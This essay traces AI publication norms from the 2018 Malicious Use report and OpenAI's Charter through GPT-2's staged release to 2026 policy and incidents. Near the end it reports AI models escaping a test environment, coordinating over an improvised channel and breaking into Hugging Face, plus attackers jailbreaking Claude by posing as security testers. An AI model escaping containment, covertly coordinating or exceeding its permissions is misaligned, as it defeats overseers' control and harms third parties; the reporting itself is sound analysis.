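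The same point also weakens his alternative. If a legislator can't sort algorithms into safe and dangerous ones, a researcher deciding what to publish will have trouble too, and criminals can ignore a community's norms as easily as they ignore laws. Norms do have the advantage of speed, because researchers see new work long before legislators do. Clark also qualified his claim with "mostly", and a "governance regime" could include laws.

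Clark later dropped his opposition to regulation. Willison (2024) described him as an early supporter of government regulation of the training of large models, but also quoted his warning that "policy is a ratchet", because governments rarely give power back. Rules on training avoid much of the omni-use problem because, although a large model may have many uses, few organisations can afford to train one, and a regulator can identify them.

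### Would norms change what people release?

Some programmers seemed willing to take responsibility. Issue 86 reports a survey of more than 100,000 developers by the programming website Stack Overflow. Asked who should consider the ramifications of AI, 47.8 percent chose the people creating it and 27.9 percent chose a government or other regulator. But saying in a survey that developers should think about consequences doesn't show that the respondents would do so themselves.

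In early April, issue 88 covered YOLOv3, a fast and free program for finding objects in images, released by researchers at the University of Washington. A section of their paper on what the work might mean includes dark jokes about Google and Facebook harvesting personal data and about the military's record with new technology. Clark found the paper "reassuringly honest" and noted that bad actors would use the program as well. The researchers had done much of what he wanted from Facebook by discussing the abuses in public, but they still released the software.

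Others were moving towards the same norm. In March Brent Hecht, who chaired the Future of Computing Academy at the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, called on researchers to list the downsides of their work. Clark interviewed him for issue 105 that July. Listing downsides doesn't stop anyone from publishing, as YOLOv3 shows, but it gives outsiders something to argue with, and a researcher who has to do it may notice a problem early enough to change the project.

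### Cloned voices and fake presidents

Just below the announcement of the report, issue 83 has an item on voice cloning at Baidu, with the sarcastic teaser "Don't worry about the omni-use concerns". Baidu's system used a small amount of a person's recorded speech to imitate their voice. Clark imagined someone hacking a device, recording its owner and producing sentences the owner had never spoken. He didn't think this was possible yet, because the best versions needed a hundred samples and still sounded like "a troll speaking from the bottom of a well".

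Baidu's researchers talked about beneficial uses for voice cloning, such as replacement voices for people who can no longer speak and audiobooks that read to children in their mother's voice, according to New Scientist's *Baidu can clone your voice after hearing just a minute of audio* (2018).

Clark was right about where voice cloning was heading. In *Voice Cloning with Very Short Samples*, Schneier links to later research that cloned voices from one to twelve seconds of audio. He also mentions a reporter who used an AI copy of his own voice to get past Lloyds Bank's voice check.

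It's much less clear that Baidu could have prevented any of this by not publishing. Adobe's VoCo could already imitate voices in 2016. Clark (2017), in *Import AI Newsletter 40*, had written about Lyrebird, a Montreal startup that said it needed as little as a minute of speech, and predicted that propaganda would "never be the same". When three companies reach roughly the same ability within about two years, one of them can't delay its spread much by withholding a paper. The case for withholding is stronger when a laboratory is far ahead, or when defenders can use the delay to fix something. A bank can drop its voice check, for example, but there is no similar fix for a person who gets a phone call from what sounds like a relative.

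One week after the klaxon, issue 84 described a demonstration at MIT by Xiao'ou Tang, founder of the Chinese face recognition company SenseTime. Tang showed footage of Barack Obama speaking that turned into Donald Trump speaking, and the reverse. Clark filmed it and posted the video on Twitter. He called Tang's demonstrations "eyebrow-raising", but made no argument about misuse and didn't ask whether SenseTime had a handbook. Perhaps he thought the danger was obvious. A demonstration also reveals much less than a paper with code. Even so, he had been harder on Facebook's body-mapping work than on SenseTime's faked footage.

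Clark returned to forgery in issue 87, when he summarised a blog post by AI practitioners who warned that plentiful data and rented GPUs were making convincing fakes easy to produce. One suggestion was to copy what governments do with banknotes, which are costly to imitate well and easy to check. Clark explains that this transfers badly because fakes come from software, and it is hard to make all software stamp its output with a mark that nobody can remove or forge. The other suggestion was to train programs to recognise fakes by showing them real and fake examples. Defenders need good forgeries to train such a detector, which is an argument for some openness. But a forger with access to the detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes.

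### How people received the report

Press coverage was mostly sympathetic, though Simonite (2018), in the Wired article *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, called the report a "sometimes lurid laundry list" of malicious uses. Simonite still took the report's main message to be that AI researchers should pay more attention to the moral burdens of their work.

Vice connected the report to deepfakes and asked who should have access to tools like TensorFlow, Google's free machine learning library, which people had adapted to make them. TensorFlow is difficult for anyone arguing for less openness, because a very large number of people used it for ordinary work and Google could hardly have kept it from people who swap faces without keeping it from everyone else.

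The sharpest criticism came from Kenan Malik in the Observer. *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence* (Malik, 2018) credited the report with dealing with real technology rather than an AI apocalypse, but criticised its examples. Malik wrote that if a cleaning robot can carry a bomb up to a finance minister, the building has terrible security and a human bomber could do the same. He added that terrorists had recently done more with cars than with advanced technology. He also argued that Photoshop had been around for about 30 years and had made people more sceptical of pictures, and that fake news spread for social reasons, such as people's willingness to believe whatever suits them.

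Malik is right about the robot scenario, which mostly shows poor security. AI adds little to it except distance between the killer and the victim. His Photoshop argument is weaker because it leaves out the effort involved. The report's case rested on AI making old attacks easy enough to carry out in bulk, and a good fake video used to take far more skill than a doctored photo. Clark made a similar point in issue 100, where he mentioned that he had bet a cocktail on when the first deepfake political scandal would come. He expected people to start making fake AI images as casually as memes, which would quite abruptly change what people could trust online.

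Malik also feared that, to keep AI safe, people would accept more surveillance or let a select few individuals and institutions control certain research findings. The report had offered sharing within trusted groups as an option to study and did not recommend it outright. But Clark was now telling readers that full openness would probably have to end, and he couldn't say who would be in the select few.

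The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was one of the institutions that released the report. In its own short account, EFF was most concerned that today's computers are insecure, which makes them a poor base for important machine learning systems. It didn't mention withholding research. Peter Eckersley, the group's chief computer scientist, told E-Commerce Times that algorithms would become very good at manipulating people, and that individuals and societies needed "immune systems" against them. Both concerns point towards stronger defences, which people generally build faster when they can study the attacks.

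Another security expert, Schneier (2018), wrote that spring that AI was the most promising technology he had seen for bringing defence level with attack, though he admitted that many of his details were likely to be wrong. His essay was not a reply to the report. Issue 82 gives a small example of AI used for defence. Researchers at Singapore Management University trained a network to recognise dangerous links, using 15 million web addresses, about a million of them malicious. They published the method, so any security company could use it, as could a criminal looking for addresses that would escape detection.

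### Open access in April

In April 2018, researchers from DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and several universities pledged not to submit to, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge for access. Clark supported them in issue 92, writing that free online papers had made it "dramatically easier" for newcomers to understand the latest research and that he struggled to see how a closed journal would help. The journal replied that it could coexist with open publication and would connect different fields.

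Clark's support for open access in April doesn't contradict what he had written in February, when he was asking whether researchers should publish some things at all. A paywall only limits who can read a paper after publication, and a well-funded attacker can pay for access while a student without a university library may not be able to. Still, Clark didn't mention that the two positions are in tension. In April he liked that open access let strangers quickly reach the frontier of the field, which was much of what had worried him in February.

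Clark could hold both views by treating openness as the default and making exceptions for dangerous work, but then someone has to choose the exceptions. The first item in issue 92 would have been a reasonable candidate. Chinese researchers had built a face recognition network small enough to run on a phone chip in 24 milliseconds, with over 99 percent accuracy on a standard test. Clark wrote that work like this would make it easier to deploy such systems more widely, but he didn't discuss whether it should have been released.

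## The OpenAI Charter of April 2018 and what followed, to 2026

While Clark was warning his readers that full openness would probably have to end, the leaders of OpenAI, his employer, were arguing about how to pay for computers. OpenAI had started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Many of its founders' emails are now public because Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued. OpenAI (2024) published some of them in its own defence, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines these with messages from the court documents.

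In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Researchers had learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, so a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later he wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of work better than people.

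A nonprofit funded by donations couldn't raise that kind of money, so the founders discussed starting a company. Musk wanted to "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, feared he could end up with absolute control of AGI, and the talks collapsed in September. By January 2018 the founders were considering an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Members of the safety team objected, and Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. He also wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google".

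On February 20, the day the Malicious Use report came out, OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk was leaving the board. The stated reason was a possible future conflict of interest, since his company Tesla was doing more AI work. That may well be true, but the emails show that he had also lost a fight over control and threatened to withdraw. In the same post, OpenAI said it needed more funders to pay for staff and compute, and promised a statement of principles "in the coming months".

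### Openness before the Charter

OpenAI's founders had never promised to publish everything. In November 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Brockman wrote in January 2016 that only the mission was fixed and everything else, including openness, was a tactic. In an email that year quoted by Fortune (2024), Sutskever wrote more bluntly that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open", and Musk agreed.

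There was a commercial argument too. On January 31, 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at Tesla, told Musk that a laboratory that couldn't compete with Google but still published its research might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any new algorithm almost immediately and run it on far more computers. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would pay for the research.

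Before the Charter existed, people close to OpenAI had two reasons for publishing less, to prevent harm and to stop helping a rival. Brundage and colleagues had worried about this mix of motives.

### The four principles

OpenAI published the Charter on April 9, 2018, too late for the January to March issues of Import AI. Issue 90, in mid-April, gave it one line and a link under "OpenAI Bits & Pieces". Clark gave far more space in that issue to the Future of Computing Academy, whose members wanted reviewers to be very critical of research proposals likely to do net harm. He called this "an acutely dangerous path" and thought that any "forbidden" research would probably create more problems than it solved. This is surprising, because he had called for limits on publication seven weeks earlier. The two views are compatible if researchers may study anything but not publish all of it, though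 Clark didn't draw that distinction.

OpenAI set out four principles in the Charter:

- **Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI will use any influence it has over AGI for the benefit of all, and will avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Its primary duty is to humanity, although it expects to need a lot of money.
- **Long-term safety.** OpenAI will do the research needed to make AGI safe. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.
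- **Technical leadership.** OpenAI must itself be at the cutting edge, because safety and policy advocacy alone would not be enough.
- **Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI will work with other institutions and provide public goods that help society on the way to AGI.

The third principle makes the others harder to keep, because staying at the cutting edge took money that OpenAI didn't have, and investors usually want something in return.

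The Charter covers publishing in a single sentence under its fourth principle. The public goods OpenAI provided at the time included "publishing most of our AI research", but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

The Charter's sentence on publishing is a forecast of OpenAI's own behaviour rather than a rule. OpenAI named no capability that it would keep back and nobody who would decide. The promise to stop competing has at least a rough trigger, but the sentence on publishing has none, so almost any later decision would be consistent with it. OpenAI also gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, and did not mention the competition with Google.

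The Malicious Use report had been more concrete than the Charter. Of the report's options, assessing risks before publication is the closest to what the Charter describes, since someone has to judge which papers raise safety concerns, but the Charter sets up no procedure for doing so. It doesn't mention offering models through a central service, which later became OpenAI's business. It also doesn't mention sharing hazardous work within trusted groups, although "cooperation" could include that. OpenAI did give a public reason for publishing less, as Brundage and colleagues had wanted, but only once, in advance and in general terms.

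The Charter also separates safety research, which people should share, from other research, which may need protection. In practice the two overlap. A paper on how to break a model's safeguards is safety research, but it also helps anyone who wants to break them.

### Who wrote it, and did the report matter?

The Charter names no drafters. OpenAI says it reflects a strategy refined over two years, with feedback from "many people internal and external to OpenAI". Altman sent Musk a draft on April 2 and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied 51 minutes later, "Sounds fine". The published text differs from that draft by only a few words. For example, the draft's definition of AGI referred to "creative work", while the final version refers to work in general. The sentence on publishing didn't change.

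Some of the Charter's ideas appear in Brockman's email to Musk of January 31, almost three weeks before the report came out. Brockman wrote that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", which is almost the Charter's wording. He also wrote that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race, which is the thinking behind the Charter's promise to stop competing.

There is better evidence about Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation drew on more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes, which show that he argued for that promise, also called the "merge and assist" clause. According to a passage of the investigation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, he later gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands that included keeping the clause. But the clause is about competing developers who neglect safety, a subject the Malicious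 Use report had deliberately left out.

Clark may also have contributed to the Charter. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) gives his title that April as strategy and communications director, and a company's statement of principles would normally pass through that office. No published document shows that it did. The report could have influenced the Charter's sentence on publishing, since the OpenAI staff who co-wrote the report had known its contents for months. The idea can't have originated in the report, because Sutskever's email predates the Oxford workshop by a year.

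### GPT-2 and the staged release

The Charter's first big test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue for several paragraphs in a matching style, though it often lost the thread. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* described the system and announced the release of a version less than a tenth as large. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, and quoted the Charter's sentence on publishing to support the decision. Clark, Amodei and Brundage, the last of whom had joined OpenAI since the report, helped write both the report and the announcement, so the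 report's link to OpenAI's practice is much clearer here than its link to the Charter.

OpenAI then tried a staged release, publishing larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It also gave several research groups early access, a small version of the report's idea of sharing with trusted groups. By November OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse". In a Cornell survey, readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size, so releasing the full model added little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

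Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and NVIDIA, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Other critics doubted that withholding the model would achieve much. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduates of Brown University, released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They had no special expertise in language models and argued that anyone who wanted to misuse one could do the same.

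The replication is strong evidence that OpenAI could delay the spread of GPT-2 by only a few months. The lack of misuse is harder to interpret. Criminals may have had no use for a model that could not stay coherent, or some may have used it without OpenAI noticing. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the concern about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each. "Misplaced" is fair for GPT-2 itself, but holding back a harmless model sacrificed little and was useful practice, since nobody knew beforehand how to do it.

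### What became of the Charter

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, with returns for the first investors capped at 100 times what they put in. For a while, the Charter had more legal weight there than most corporate statements of principle do. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost money. The operating agreement, quoted by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, also placed the mission and the Charter's principles above any duty to make a profit.

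OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. According to Delaware News (2025), one condition was that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, and the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires it to publish the Charter. However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the promise to stop competing is not legally binding because it is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation. The mission now takes priority over profit only in decisions about safety and security.

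OpenAI rewrote the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and the version in the 2025 form drops every reference to safety, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026 Altman published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. As Desmarais (2026) notes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, they contain no promise to stop competing. They also don't mention publishing research. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This is weaker than the old promise because OpenAI would pause alongside its rivals rather than give way to one of them.

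In June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide for its public policy agenda. The Charter is still on its website, as the agreement with California requires. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by its promise to stop competing and to explain how it would carry out that promise. The request is reasonable because several companies in 2026 are much closer to AGI than anyone was in 2018.

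The nonprofit still has some power. Its safety committee can halt a release, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a delay. But according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they are supposed to supervise themselves. The two exceptions are Kolter and the safety researcher Paul Christiano.

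### Who gets the strongest models in 2026

Central access became the normal way to release a powerful model. In 2020, OpenAI began selling remote access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It said this made misuse easier to stop and helped pay for research, so its safety and commercial reasons were hard to separate.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights (the trained parameters) of another language model until August 2025, when it released two under the name gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and found that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Brundage and colleagues had described this kind of assessment before publication, and it was much better than the one OpenAI had managed for GPT-2. Other developers' releases limit the effect of such an assessment. By late 2026 the best open-weight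 models came from China and were only some months behind the strongest closed ones.

The idea of trusted groups has also come back. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers a secure workplace, conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication, some of the details the Malicious Use report left open. Two weeks later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

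Governments have become involved too, partly through the kind of export controls that Clark and his co-authors on the Malicious Use report had hoped to avoid. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a presidential order of June 2026 that asks companies to show the US government their best models up to 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary, and the order rules out licensing. Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor will probably not treat the next request as voluntary. Clark had wanted researchers to take decisions about what to release more seriously, and those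 decisions now partly belong to officials who have published few of their criteria.

### How the forecasts turned out

The report's five-year horizon ended in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the strong evidence dates from after that, so the report's predictions were often early even when they got the direction right.

The report's forecast about digital attacks has held up best, and documented attacks now support it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The attackers had fooled Claude by pretending to be security testers. Claude sometimes invented passwords that didn't work. Outside researchers complained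 that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check the account.

The prediction about tailored phishing also has better support now than the Twitter experiment gave it. Heiding and colleagues emailed 101 people for their 2024 study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Messages researched and written entirely by AI got 54 percent of recipients to click, the same as messages by human experts, while generic ones got 12 percent. The study doesn't measure how often criminals use AI this way.

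AI has also become very good at finding flaws in software. Clubic, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), reports more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, a surge that the security firm VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of them, but since the total has doubled, the number exploited has also about doubled, to roughly 1,400.

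Defenders find many of these flaws first but struggle to repair them. Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), cites a count of 217 AI-found flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. The solution is usually clear, which would favour defence according to the Malicious Use report, but someone has to find the time to apply it.

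In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models, with no human attacker directing them, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through an improvised channel, and some 700 joined the attack. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Brundage and colleagues had excluded accidents from their report, so the incident doesn't count as a success for their forecast, but it does show what a malicious person with similar models could do.

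**Physical attacks.** The evidence here is thinner, and neither of the two cases below looks much like the report's scenario of a cleaning robot that hunts down a finance minister. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with 117 drones it had hidden in trucks. The cheap drones destroyed bombers worth vastly more, which is the gap in cost between attack and defence that the report had predicted. But the attacker was a state at war, and people piloted the drones, reportedly with AI software as a backup if the signal failed. In January 2025 a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosives. Police called it the first such case they knew of in the United States. He used AI much as he might have used a search engine, and drove the truck there himself.

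**Political attacks.** Convincing forgeries have appeared, as the report predicted. In June 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. A US official called the attempts unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. The report's prediction about surveillance also has some support. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with proposals for monitoring social media. Asking for help with a proposal is far less than running a system like the one that leads to Avinash's arrest in the report's story, and OpenAI said that malicious users were mostly adding AI to their existing methods.

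Fake sexual images have done more obvious harm than fake videos of presidents. Reddit users needed some technical skill to swap faces in 2017, but a "nudification" app needs only a photo of a classmate or colleague. The problem grew large enough that the European Union banned such apps, and the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that the ban had taken effect. The ban targets one use of image generation and leaves the general technology legal, which avoids much of the difficulty Clark saw in regulating something "omni-use". It will be hard to enforce because anyone can run an open-weight image model at home.
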